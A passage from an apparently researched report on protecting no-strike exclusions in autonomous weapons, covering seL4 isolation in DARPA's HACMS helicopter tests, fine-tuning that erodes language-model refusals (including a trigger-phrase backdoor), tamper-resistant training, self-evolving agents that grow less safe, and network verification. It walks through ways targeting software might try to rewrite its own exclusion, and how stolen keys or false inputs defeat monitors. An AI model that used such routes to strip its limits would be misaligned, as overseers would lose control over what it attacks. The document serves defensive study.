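A frozen recogniser also becomes outdated when an army introduces a new type of ambulance or the fighting moves to a snowy region. Updating the recogniser changes the monitor, so engineers would have to verify the monitor again. Nobody can verify a trained recogniser as thoroughly as they can verify a braking formula.

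People can sometimes replace a recognition rule with one based on measurement. The two sides might agree on a road and certain hours for evacuating the wounded, and a monitor could forbid all attacks near that road during those hours. This would protect ambulances that no camera could recognise, along with their escorts and any civilians travelling with them. It would also protect enemy tanks on the road, so commanders would probably accept such a rule only for limited places and periods.

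### When no safe action is left

The guarantee applies only if the system starts in the safe region and the backup can keep it there. Before launch, a weapon's easy backup is not to fire. A loitering munition in flight can usually break off and circle. Soon after it begins its final dive, it can no longer pull out.

Suppose a munition dives at 50 metres per second, at 60 degrees to the ground, and can pull up at 30 metres per second squared, about three times the acceleration of gravity. If its speed stays constant, it follows an arc with a radius of 50²/30, or about 83 metres, and loses 83 × (1 − cos 60°), or about 42 metres of height, before it levels out. If the software takes half a second to react, the munition falls another 22 metres before it starts to pull up. The software therefore has to detect a reason to stop while the munition is still about 63 metres up, roughly 1.5 seconds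 before impact. If an ambulance drives into view one second before impact, the monitor can't pull the munition out of its dive in time, even if it detects the ambulance without error.

As a last resort, the monitor could disarm the warhead or steer towards empty ground. Disarming could work if the fuse allows it, though the falling munition could still kill someone. Steering would require the software to judge which ground is empty, which brings back the recognition problem. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues mention a method that tries to minimise damage once a collision is unavoidable, but that is a much weaker guarantee than preventing the collision.

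A designer can also make the monitor approve the whole dive before it begins. As in shielding, the monitor would assume the worst about what might enter the area. A car moving at 15 metres per second covers about 22 metres in the last 1.5 seconds, so the monitor would forbid the dive if any vehicle was moving within 22 metres of the edge of the expected blast. It would only need to detect movement, which is easier than identifying ambulances. The rule would not protect a parked ambulance, and in a busy town it would block most attacks.

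Circling is only a temporary backup, because the munition eventually runs out of battery or fuel. A monitor that checks only the next few seconds could keep the munition away from a hospital for half an hour and then let it fall on a school. To prevent this, the safety function has to include the remaining energy, and the monitor has to send the munition to a safe crash site while it still has enough energy to get there.

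Some weapons have no safe backup action to begin with. For a Patriot battery facing a possible missile, both firing and holding fire can kill people. A monitor can enforce whichever choice people have made in advance, but the kind of proof that works for a geographic boundary cannot show that either choice is safe.

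## Isolating protected code in the Little Bird helicopter

A safety monitor works only while the software it restrains cannot alter it or bypass it to reach the controls. Designers can try to ensure this by keeping the monitor and its rules in memory that the other software cannot write to. DARPA tested the idea on real aircraft between 2012 and 2017 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). The larger of the programme's two aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The helicopter's mission computer ran seL4, a small operating-system core, or kernel, whose developers have proved mathematically that it keeps programs isolated from each other.

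HACMS aimed to stop hackers, but its results are also relevant to software that modifies itself, because a kernel treats a forbidden write the same way whether it comes from an intruder, a learning program or a programmer's mistake.

### What the test team could and could not do

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how DARPA hired professional hackers to attack each vehicle before and after the redesign. The hackers had six weeks each time, with all the documents and source code. They had to attack remotely, and hardware was off limits. Before the redesign, they found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. According to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018), the hackers broke into the helicopter's software within an hour.

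The helicopter has a flight computer, which keeps it stable, and a mission computer, which handles the ground link and the route. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes how Boeing's engineers rebuilt the mission computer in stages. They put the existing software in a virtual machine on top of seL4, split it into partitions, and rewrote the most important parts, such as encryption and mission management, as small, separate programs. They left the camera software, which they assumed had weaknesses, in a Linux virtual machine.

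In a later round, the hackers started with administrator rights inside the Linux partition, as though they had already broken in. They attacked the programme's other aircraft, a small quadcopter, from its Linux partition during flight. They destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. After six weeks, they had not broken out of the partition on either aircraft.

The project's last phase came closest to testing an exclusion. Both aircraft received a geofence, a monitor that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. seL4 protected the geofence from tampering. During a flight in February 2017, rogue camera software tried to divert the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. The attempt failed, as did a virus from an infected maintenance device. Two test pilots were aboard, according to DARPA.

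The hackers did not break in during the six weeks, but they might have with more time. Still, they tested the isolation more severely than most self-modification would. A program that learns during a mission usually adjusts its own parameters, and nothing in particular would lead it to attack the rest of the computer, whereas the hackers knew the whole design and were trying to get out. They would be a better model for software that can write code and whose objective is easier to achieve with a restriction removed.

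### Capabilities

seL4 controls access with capabilities. A capability is a record that names one object, such as a page of memory or a message channel, and lists what its holder may do with it. The kernel stores these records itself, so a program can use its capabilities but cannot forge or edit them. A program with no capability for an object cannot use that object at all.

Ordinary systems, by contrast, typically check who is asking against a list of permitted users. Heiser (2026) points out in *seL4* that attackers can trick a privileged program on such a system into misusing its rights on their behalf. With capabilities, designers can draw up the full set of permissions before launch and see which parts of the system can affect which others.

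Suppose an armed drone used the helicopter's layout. Its targeting software, which learns during the mission, runs in one partition. Another partition holds the monitor and a rule that forbids attacks within 500 metres of a stored position. Only the monitor has a capability for the weapon release, so every attack needs its approval. The targeting software can send messages to the monitor but has no other access to it.

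### An attempt to change 500 to 0

During the mission, the targeting software finds that it would score better with a smaller radius, and tries to change the 500 to 0. It has several ways to try:

1. **Write to the address directly.** The processor translates every address a program uses, with tables that the kernel has set up. The targeting software's table has no entry for the monitor's memory, so the processor stops the instruction before anything changes and passes control to the kernel, which treats it as a fault.
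2. **Ask the kernel for access.** A program can ask the kernel to add a page of memory to its table, but it has to present a capability for that page. The kernel looks in the targeting software's store of capabilities, finds none for the monitor's page, and refuses the request.
3. **Obtain the capability from another program.** Programs can pass capabilities to each other, but only over channels that carry the right to do so. The designers gave this channel the right to send messages and nothing more.
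4. **Send the monitor a message asking for a radius of 0.** The kernel delivers this one, because the channel exists for messages. What happens next depends entirely on the monitor's code.

The fourth attempt shows that a designer could undo the protection by letting the monitor accept new settings by message, perhaps for convenience during testing. The targeting software could then remove the exclusion without breaking any of the kernel's rules. On this channel, the monitor should therefore accept only proposed attacks and check that each one is well formed.

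### What the proofs establish

Two of seL4's theorems cover the attempts that the kernel or the processor refused, and both hold whatever a program does or learns. Authority confinement means that no sequence of requests can give a program more access than the original policy allows. Integrity means that a program cannot change data unless the policy lets it.

Other proofs connect these theorems to the kernel's code. One shows that the C code behaves as its specification describes. Another shows, for some processors, that the compiled program behaves as the C code does. *seL4 Proofs*, published by the seL4 Foundation, which maintains the kernel, reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since the main proof was finished in 2009.

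The kernel is tiny by operating system standards. Heiser gives 8,500 lines of C for the version that was first verified. The original proof took 200,000 lines and 11 person-years. The kernel now has 10,000 to 12,000 lines, and the proofs have grown to well over a million lines as they have come to cover more properties and processors.

Verifying all of the helicopter's code would have taken too much work, so the engineers used isolation, which let them leave most of it unverified. According to Heiser, the effort of proving code correct grows with the square of the specification's size. The helicopter's original mission software had 87,000 lines, about ten times as many as the kernel. If its specification were also ten times as long, proving it correct would take about 100 times as much effort as the kernel did, or more than 1,000 person-years. The whole aircraft side of HACMS lasted four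 and a half years and cost $18 million, according to *SMACCM*, a project history by Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4.

### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the places where an error could still occur. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of low-level processor instructions and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. They also assume that the hardware works as its makers describe and that nobody has tampered with it.

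Another assumption concerns devices that can write to memory without going through the processor, as many cameras and network cards do. The address tables that stopped the first attempt do not restrict these devices. A separate piece of hardware can, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* page notes that no current proof accounts for it.

The kernel also enforces whatever permissions it receives, including wrong ones. If an engineer accidentally gives the targeting software a capability to write to the monitor's page, seL4 will allow the change from 500 to 0. Tools can generate the permissions from a diagram of the system and check that the two match, which makes this mistake less likely, but someone still has to draw the diagram correctly.

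The proofs do not rule out that a program could learn a secret by measuring how long operations take. That could expose a password but would not change the exclusion. The greater danger for a monitor is that other software uses so much processor time that the monitor runs too late. One version of seL4 limits each program's share of processor time. In Heiser's example, a network driver may use 2 microseconds in every 10, leaving 80% of the time for everything else. A designer can also keep a late monitor from endangering people near the target by requiring its approval for each attack, so that no attack happens if the monitor stalls.

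It is unclear whether the helicopter's own software met all these conditions. The original mission computer had an x86 processor, while the most complete proofs in 2018 were for an ARM chip. The flight computer ran a commercial operating system with no such proof, which Cofer and colleagues considered acceptable because outsiders could reach it only through the mission computer. The flight tests are good evidence for the design, but they do not show that the theorems covered every part of that aircraft.

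The proofs assume that some low-level hardware handling is correct, and errors have been found in it. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes two, fixed in July, that also affected verified versions. One could crash the kernel. The other could, in rare circumstances, let one program alter a value belonging to another, which isolation is supposed to prevent.

### Protecting the software before it runs

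seL4 can protect the exclusion only while seL4 is running. Someone could change the stored software while the weapon is switched off, or install a different version before launch. Designers have several ways to deal with this.

**Read-only memory** is a chip whose contents the weapon cannot change. It suits permanent rules, such as the requirement that the monitor approve every attack, but not a no-strike list that headquarters updates every day. Computers usually copy a program into ordinary memory before running it, so the kernel must still protect the running copy.

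Signed updates let a weapon check who approved its software. The developer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the update, and the weapon checks it with a matching public key. The public key cannot produce signatures, so software on the weapon cannot approve its own edits. An old version with fewer exclusions still has a valid signature, so the weapon also needs a version number that can only go up.

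Each time the weapon switches on, start-up checks compare the software's fingerprint with a list of approved ones. A fingerprint is a short number computed from the whole program, and with a modern method even a tiny change to the program gives a different one. A small program in read-only memory checks the kernel, and each part then checks the next before starting it. Software that saves what it has learned fails the check because its fingerprint no longer matches, so the designer has to discard the learning after each mission or leave the learned part outside the check.

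**Remote attestation** gives a remote operator evidence of which software a weapon is running. The operator sends the weapon a random number, and a protected chip signs it along with the software's fingerprints. The random number stops the weapon from replaying an old response. The operator can then refuse to launch a weapon whose software has changed, though attestation does not prevent the change. An operator can check a drone with no radio link, like the one in Zaporizhzhia, only before launch. *Briefcase Full of Proofs* (Cofer, 2021) reports that DARPA's later CASE project included attestation software with its own formal proofs.

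The table shows how each measure deals with the four ways a weapon can change. It covers only the parts designers have chosen to protect, so an unprotected recogniser can still change in any of these ways.

| Measure | Learning during a mission | Retraining between missions | Software editing itself | Changes by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory isolation | Blocks | Does not block, because the new version arrives before launch | Blocks while the kernel is running | Blocks intruders confined to another partition |
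| Read-only memory | Blocks changes to the stored copy | Blocks | Blocks changes to the stored copy | Blocks, unless someone replaces the chip |
| Signed updates | Does not block | Blocks unapproved versions | Blocks edits that have to be installed as updates | Blocks people without the key |
| Start-up checks | Block saved changes at the next start | Block unapproved versions | Block saved edits at the next start | Block altered software at the next start |
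| Remote attestation | Reveals changes if repeated during the mission | Reveals them before launch | Reveals them if repeated | Reveals them before launch |

If the authorised people approve a retrained version with a weaker exclusion, its signature will be valid and it will pass the start-up checks and attestation. Only read-only memory would block it, and the same people can replace the chip.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

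Nuclear weapons offer an older example of a prohibition that the main control system cannot remove. The United States has fitted many of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, which are locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Some weapons also have sensors that prevent arming until they detect the acceleration or fall expected on the way to a target. Other interlocks keep electrical power away from the detonators until a specific signal arrives. A fault or an intruder in the computer that aims the weapon could not set it off on its own, because these devices also depend on inputs from outside that computer.

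A similar interlock could enforce some exclusions on an autonomous weapon. A munition's fuse could have its own clock and position receiver, and stay unarmed outside a permitted area or after a certain hour. Even if the targeting software rewrote itself completely, it could not arm the warhead outside those limits. This would be simpler and easier to inspect than a protected partition on a shared computer.

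The nuclear devices work partly because their conditions are simple. A lock checks a code, and a sensor measures a force. Neither has to identify what the weapon is about to hit, as an exclusion for ambulances must.

A nuclear weapon is locked by default until people release it, while an exclusion forbids a few attacks by a weapon that is otherwise free to act. An army could copy the nuclear default by requiring a code for each launch, which would unlock the weapon for, for example, two hours in one valley. But nuclear weapons are few and heavily guarded, while cheap drones number in the thousands and enemies will capture some of them. With enough time, an enemy could replace a captured drone's fuse.

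### False inputs to an intact rule

Isolation protects the text of a rule from changes but doesn't ensure that the rule's inputs are accurate. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that hackers who controlled the helicopter's camera partition could still send incorrect data to the mission manager, which therefore checked what it received.

Such checks catch large, sudden errors. If a drone flies at 60 metres per second, the monitor can reject a reported jump of 3 kilometres in one second. Gradual errors are harder to catch. If the reported position drifts by 1 metre per second, it will be wrong by 600 metres after ten minutes, which is enough to defeat the 500-metre rule. The monitor would approve the attack with its rule unaltered, and start-up checks and attestation would not detect the error. An independent position sensor would help, provided the same interference did not affect it too.

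A false label is even harder to catch because it may look exactly like a true one. If the monitor checks labels against its own recogniser, that recogniser can still be inaccurate even when isolation keeps other software from altering it.

In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan, a former White House cybersecurity official, makes the general point that a system can remain unpredictable even when each component behaves exactly as proven.

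### The holder of the signing key

Anyone who holds the signing key can replace an exclusion with a weaker one, and the weapon will accept the change. Stealing the key may be easier than defeating the kernel. HACMS did not address this problem. Cofer and colleagues assumed that every command from an authorised user was legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft, because they thought limiting in advance what such a user could do would be a mistake. They saw no straightforward defence against someone who had stolen an authorised user's identity.

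Requiring more than one key to authorise an update makes forgery harder. Suppose, for illustration, that each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year and that the thefts are independent, which they would not be if all the keys were kept in the same safe. A weapon that accepts one key then has a 1% chance of accepting a forged update. One that needs any two of three keys has a chance of about 0.03%, and it can still be updated if one key is lost. Arkin's prototype similarly required two people to authorise a change to the laws of war in its long-term store.

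A signature also shows who approved an update but not whether the update is correct. The HACMS team used a tool to assemble the helicopter's software automatically from its design, and most of that tool had not been formally proved correct. If such a tool dropped an exclusion by mistake, the key holders could sign the result in good faith.

Researchers have more recently tried to reduce the trust placed in authorised commands. In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) combine seL4 with a runtime monitor to protect a drone when attackers control both its ground station and some of its own software. A fixed monitor of this kind could block an order to attack a protected place even if it came with valid credentials. But somebody has to be able to update the monitor, so attackers could try to steal that person's key instead.

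If government officials hold all the keys and agree to remove an exclusion, the keys cannot stop them. Nuclear locks likewise stop people who lack the codes but not the leaders who control them. The owner could give one key to an outside body, but few armed forces would let an outsider veto changes to their weapons in wartime.

### Recent work and military use

Heiser reports that seL4 now runs in national security systems and in mass-produced electric cars. At a hacking conference in 2021, DARPA invited the public to steal a drone protected by seL4, and nobody succeeded. HACMS researchers had studied how their methods might apply to networked weapon systems, satellites and ground robots. Collins Aerospace (2025) described an initial integration of seL4 with its software for managing air-vehicle missions. That software controls autonomous behaviours and connects to "effectors", a military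 term that can include weapons. No armed force is publicly known to use seL4 to protect a target exclusion from a weapon's own targeting software.

The proofs have expanded in 2026. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the main security proofs are now complete for 64-bit ARM processors, which are common in drones and phones. The version of seL4 that limits each program's processor time has a proof of correctness on another type of processor, and researchers are extending that proof to ARM. The latest release, 17.0.0, fixes further faults in code outside the proofs, including some that the AI company Anthropic found.

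The proofs still apply only to a kernel running on a single processor core, while a drone's recogniser normally needs many cores or a graphics processor. A graphics processor also reads and writes memory directly, and the proofs assume that devices of this kind are absent or well behaved. One of the verified ARM versions is for a small Nvidia board with a graphics processor, but the proofs would not cover what that processor did. A cautious designer would therefore run the recogniser on a separate computer and connect it to the monitor by a narrow message link, much as the Little Bird's engineers kept flight control apart from the mission computer.

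## What further training does to restrictions a model has learned

The Little Bird's engineers could protect the geofence because it was a separate program in a known part of memory. Many restrictions in AI systems aren't stored in one known place. A language model that refuses to help build a bomb does so because training adjusted its weights, which may number in the billions, rather than because of a specific line of code. Developers could give a weapon an exclusion in the same way, by training its network to give ambulances a low target score. Every later round of training would adjust the same weights that produce the exclusion.

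### How training on one task damages another

Training adjusts a network's weights only to reduce the error on its training examples. If an old behaviour depends on the same weights as the new task, training can change that behaviour while the measured error keeps falling.

Further training can undo a restriction without changing the weight that encodes it, even in a network with only two weights. Suppose the network calculates a target score by adding 1 for a boxy body and subtracting 3 for a red cross, and the weapon attacks at a score of 2 or more. A marked ambulance has both features and scores −2, so the weapon spares it. The enemy then introduces a boxy troop carrier, which has no cross and scores only 1. Developers retrain the network on pictures of the carrier until it scores 5, which raises the weight for a boxy body from 1 to 5. None of the pictures contains a cross, so the weight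 for the cross stays at −3. The ambulance now scores 5 − 3 = 2, and the weapon attacks it. A test that used only pictures of carriers would show the improvement but miss this error.

Training a network on a new task can degrade something it learned earlier, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) reviews the usual remedies. Developers can mix examples of the old task into the new data, freeze some of the weights, or penalise changes to the weights that matter most to the old task. These methods often reduce forgetting, but none is guaranteed to prevent it. Some ambulance pictures in the new data would probably have prevented the error above, but people collecting footage of enemy carriers may not think to include them.

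### Language models that lost their refusals

Researchers have measured this kind of erosion most thoroughly in language models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and customers often fine-tune them, or train them further for their own purposes. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public collections of ordinary questions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers rated 5, the most harmful.

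| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (text) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (text) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca (text) | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly (text) | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (pictures and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

A single pass through the data was enough to cause these changes. The damage was greater in some categories, such as malware and fraud, so an overall average can hide a worse result for one kind of request.

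Mixing refusals into the training data only partly helped. Adding 250 refusal examples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples the rate was 22.1%, still four times what it was before fine-tuning. The original refusals came from a more elaborate training process, which may be why simple examples did not restore them.

Researchers are not yet certain why further training can weaken a model's restrictions. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model forgets them, or that training it to be helpful conflicts with training it to refuse. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises other proposals, including that refusal training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, or depends on a small part of the network. If either is right, the restriction was shallow from the start. Speculatively, a targeting network might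 learn an exclusion just as shallowly.

People can also remove refusals deliberately, and the retrained model may still pass a safety test. Qi and colleagues trained one model to misbehave only when a request contained a trigger phrase. It gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of test requests, and to 63.3% of the same requests with the phrase added. A retrained recogniser could pass every test on ambulances and still fail to recognise those with a particular mark.

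### Training a model to resist tampering

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method meant to make learned restrictions harder to remove. Each round simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, measures how much of the restricted ability returns, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. The method is also meant to keep the model's answers on other subjects unchanged.

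They applied the method to Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and measured its knowledge of biosecurity with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. The undefended model scored 70.5%. The defended model scored 28.1% before any attack and averaged 35.2% after 26 different fine-tuning attacks. With an earlier defence called RMU, the score rose from 31.2% to 64.9% under the same attacks. The new method also considerably lowered the model's score on general knowledge, from 67.3% to 54.7%.

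The method did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time against the defended model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. This result is more relevant to exclusions than the biosecurity result. A model can be safe because it lacks dangerous knowledge, but a weapon that spares ambulances by recognising them already has the knowledge it would need to attack them.

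Later tests were less favourable. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which the method resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. According to *TamperBench* (2026), developers of such defences often report that they withstand thousands of training steps, but independent testers report several hundred for the best ones.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

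O'Brien and colleagues instead trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after filtering the training data to remove documents that contained terms linked to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' general abilities.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid a safeguard the team had added to another model after training.

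Models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when somebody put it in the question. Filtering out toxic text has also failed to make models reliably safer. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to comply.

Developers could filter a weapon's training data to keep it from recognising a type of target. If its network had never trained on pictures of people, an army that wanted to use it against people would have to train it to find them. But this would be a weaker obstacle than in biology, because pictures of people are free. O'Brien and colleagues count on good data being hard to collect, and cite a cost of over $200,000 for the biosecurity, chemical and cyber test materials they drew on. Filtering also cannot create an exclusion for ambulances, because a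 network that has never trained on pictures of them will not have learned to tell them from lorries.

### Agents that change while their weights stay the same

Some systems change without people retraining them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools and can improve themselves as they work. Every model in the study that generated its own training tasks and learned from them became less safe. In the models that the team tracked, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps.

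Other agents kept the same weights but built up a memory. An agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large programming model, worked through three rounds of coding problems and stored summaries of its strategies. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this and 54.4% with the summaries available. The share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether harmless experience alone could weaken a model's restrictions. Seven models stored notes from harmless tasks and retrieved the three most relevant notes at each step of a new task. In a simulated household, all seven then carried out harmful instructions more often. The increases ranged from 3.3 to 11.9 percentage points, with GPT-4o's rate rising from 21.2% to 29.0%.

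A longer prompt can itself affect a model, so the researchers also tested five of the models with the notes replaced by extra instructions of the same length. In this control, GPT-4o's rate was 27.9% with the notes and 23.4% with the extra instructions, so the content of the notes seems to explain most of the rise. The notes described how to complete tasks and gave little guidance on when to stop. Adding notes about refusals reduced the harm but also led agents to refuse harmless tasks.

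These were simulations, and GPT-4o both graded the answers and was one of the models tested, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but the direction of the results was consistent. *SEABench* (2026) introduces a benchmark for following such agents over longer periods, which earlier tests had mostly not done.

A drone that kept notes on its successful strikes could develop the same bias, because the notes would rarely include cases where it was right to hold fire. It would still pass a start-up check of the network's fingerprint, because the weights would be unchanged. Extending the check to the notes would not stop drift within a mission.

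### What a proof about a neural network covers

Tests examine a sample of inputs, so they can miss an error that lies between two of them. Formal verification can cover every input in a defined set. For an image classifier, the set is usually one picture and all slightly altered versions of it. If *x*₀ is a picture of an ambulance and *ε* is the largest change allowed to any pixel, the property to prove is:

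if |*x*ᵢ − *x*₀ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*, the network labels *x* "ambulance".

Even if each pixel could take only three values, a picture with 10,000 pixels would have 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ versions, so no tool can try them all. Verification tools instead calculate the range of values that each part of the network can produce.

Take a network that looks at only two pixels, with brightness *p* and *q* between 0 and 1. The ambulance score minus the truck score is

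*m* = 1 − *w* × max(0, *p* − *q*),

where *w* is a weight that training has set to 3. The network labels the picture "ambulance" when *m* is positive. In the original picture *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.4, so *m* is 0.7. If each pixel may change by 0.05, *p* − *q* can be anything from 0 to 0.2, and *m* can be anything from 0.4 to 1. It is always positive, which proves the property.

In a network with many layers, these ranges can become too wide to prove anything. The tool then splits the problem into cases, such as *p* greater than *q* and *p* less than *q*, and calculates tighter ranges for each. The number of cases can grow very quickly.

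Researchers compare such tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports entries from 11 teams, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. It has at most six hours for a whole set of problems, such as 100 pictures at 3.6 minutes each.

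The competition's problem sets include VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, and a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. Researchers now try to verify networks of these sizes, but the tools can't necessarily prove every property in the problem sets. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural-network verification as an open problem. The language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained were 50 times as large as VGG16.

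A successful proof covers only one picture and its near copies, so it doesn't establish that the weapon will never attack an ambulance. If the ambulance moves sideways by a single pixel, the pixels along its edge may change from white to dark green, a much larger change than the proof allows. Another angle, some mud or a different model of ambulance changes the picture even more. Even proofs for a million pictures might not cover the ambulance the weapon encounters.

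Proving the full exclusion would require a mathematical definition of which images show an ambulance. Developers train a recogniser because nobody has such a definition.

A smaller problem is that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. A picture very close to the dividing line may therefore get a different label on different hardware. The 2026 competition tightened its rules because of this. Developers would need to allow a margin for rounding on the weapon's own computer.

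### When the weights change

A proof of this kind applies to one set of weights. Suppose retraining raises *w* in the two-pixel network from 3 to 6. The original picture still gives a positive *m* of 0.4, so the network still labels it an ambulance and passes a test on that picture. But with *p* at 0.55 and *q* at 0.35, *m* is 1 − 6 × 0.2 = −0.2, and the network labels the picture a truck. If retraining had raised *w* only to 4, the property would still have held, but developers would have needed a new calculation to know that.

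Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that safety-critical users must fully re-evaluate an updated model before deploying it, and that this often costs too much, takes too long or requires data they no longer have. For most large networks, this means repeated testing, which a United States rule requires for modified weapons.

Verification tools can reuse some earlier work. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a tool that saves how it split the verification problem into cases for the old network. If the weights change but the network's structure doesn't, the tool starts from a modified version of those splits, which will probably be useful again. It must still check each case with the new weights, so the old proof can speed up the new one but can't replace it. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) cautions that the benefit of reuse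 depends heavily on the problem. Its own method reuses work between different questions about an unchanged network, so it does not address retraining.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose doing the calculation before the update. They look for a region of weights in which a property always holds, and keep every update inside it. In the two-pixel example, the lowest possible *m* is 1 − 0.2*w*, which is positive whenever *w* is below 5. If retraining produces a *w* of 6, the software can set it to 4.9, and the original proof still applies. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update, so, as with Arkin's one-way adaptor, reviewers do not have to predict what the system will learn.

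A network confined to a small region may be unable to learn a new target, and each additional property to be preserved can shrink the region further. Finding the largest safe region is too hard for real networks, so the method uses one that can be calculated. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on tasks that included recognising handwritten digits, classifying small photographs and detecting hate speech. The property they preserved was average accuracy on an earlier task, estimated from a sample. For a weapon, the equivalent guarantee might be a high probability that it mislabels no more than 5% of ambulances like those in the sample.

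*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to prove that an update stayed within agreed limits without revealing the weights. An army could use such a proof to show an outside inspector that it had changed only a small part of a secret network. But the proof doesn't limit how much the network's behaviour changes. In the troop carrier example, changing one weight removed the ambulance's protection.

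### From language models to target recognisers

Forgetting can affect any network whose tasks share weights, so target recognisers are vulnerable in principle. The percentages from language models are a poor guide to how much recognisers would forget, because a language model has to refuse a huge variety of requests, while a recogniser chooses from a short list of classes. Developers can test every new version of a recogniser on the same several thousand pictures of ambulances, which should make forgetting easier to notice.

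Llama-2-7b-Chat refused fewer requests after training on harmless pictures and text. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), researchers trained a model that interprets pictures on harmful data, then on harmless data. In one example, the harmless data only partly undid the damage, reducing a score for bad behaviour from 95 to 55. In both cases, researchers measured what the model wrote, and neither case involved choosing targets. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical systems, identifies a tension between adapting and preserving constraints in machines that keep learning.

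The closest evidence comes from radar. *IncSAR* (2024) reports tests in which recognisers learned two new classes at a time from MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of military vehicles. Most methods began with over 99% accuracy and lost some as they learned more classes. The new method's accuracy fell by 0.78%, compared with 3.05% for a rival. This suggests that good methods can limit forgetting on a clean set of images, though recognition in war is harder, as the Zaporizhzhia strike may illustrate.

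Even a small average loss could matter for an exclusion. If a recogniser had ten equally common classes and the whole 0.78% loss fell on one of them, accuracy on that class would fall by about 8 percentage points. The MSTAR tests measured how well recognisers identify vehicles, and did not include a class that a weapon must spare.

No published study appears to have measured what retraining does to an exclusion in a target recogniser, though armed forces may have done so in secret. The experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could train a recogniser to exclude ambulances from its targets, then train it to recognise several new enemy vehicles without showing it any more ambulances, and count after each update how many ambulances it identifies as targets.

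## Programs that may rewrite themselves only with a proof

Retraining changes a network's weights but normally leaves the surrounding code alone. A program that can rewrite its own code could change anything, including the exclusion, the recogniser and the procedure for accepting further changes. Nobody has publicly reported a weapon that does this, but self-rewriting programs are the hardest case for any restriction, and computer scientists have studied them in theory for more than twenty years. Much of their work starts from the idea that a program may install a rewrite only after somebody, or the program itself, has proved something about it.

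### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may replace any part of its own software once it has proved that the replacement is beneficial. The program is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. It also holds a list of axioms, which are statements it may assume. They describe how the hardware changes from one step to the next, what the initial software is, what the designers know about the environment, and how to calculate utility, the number the machine has to maximise. A rewrite then goes through these steps:

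1. The searcher writes a candidate rewrite and starts building a proof.
2. Each line it adds must be an axiom, follow from earlier lines by a rule of inference, or record something the machine has read from its own memory. The searcher has no instruction that could add any other kind of line.
3. A checking routine looks for one particular conclusion, that running the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than carrying on with the present software.
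4. If the proof reaches that conclusion in time, the rewrite takes control. It may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

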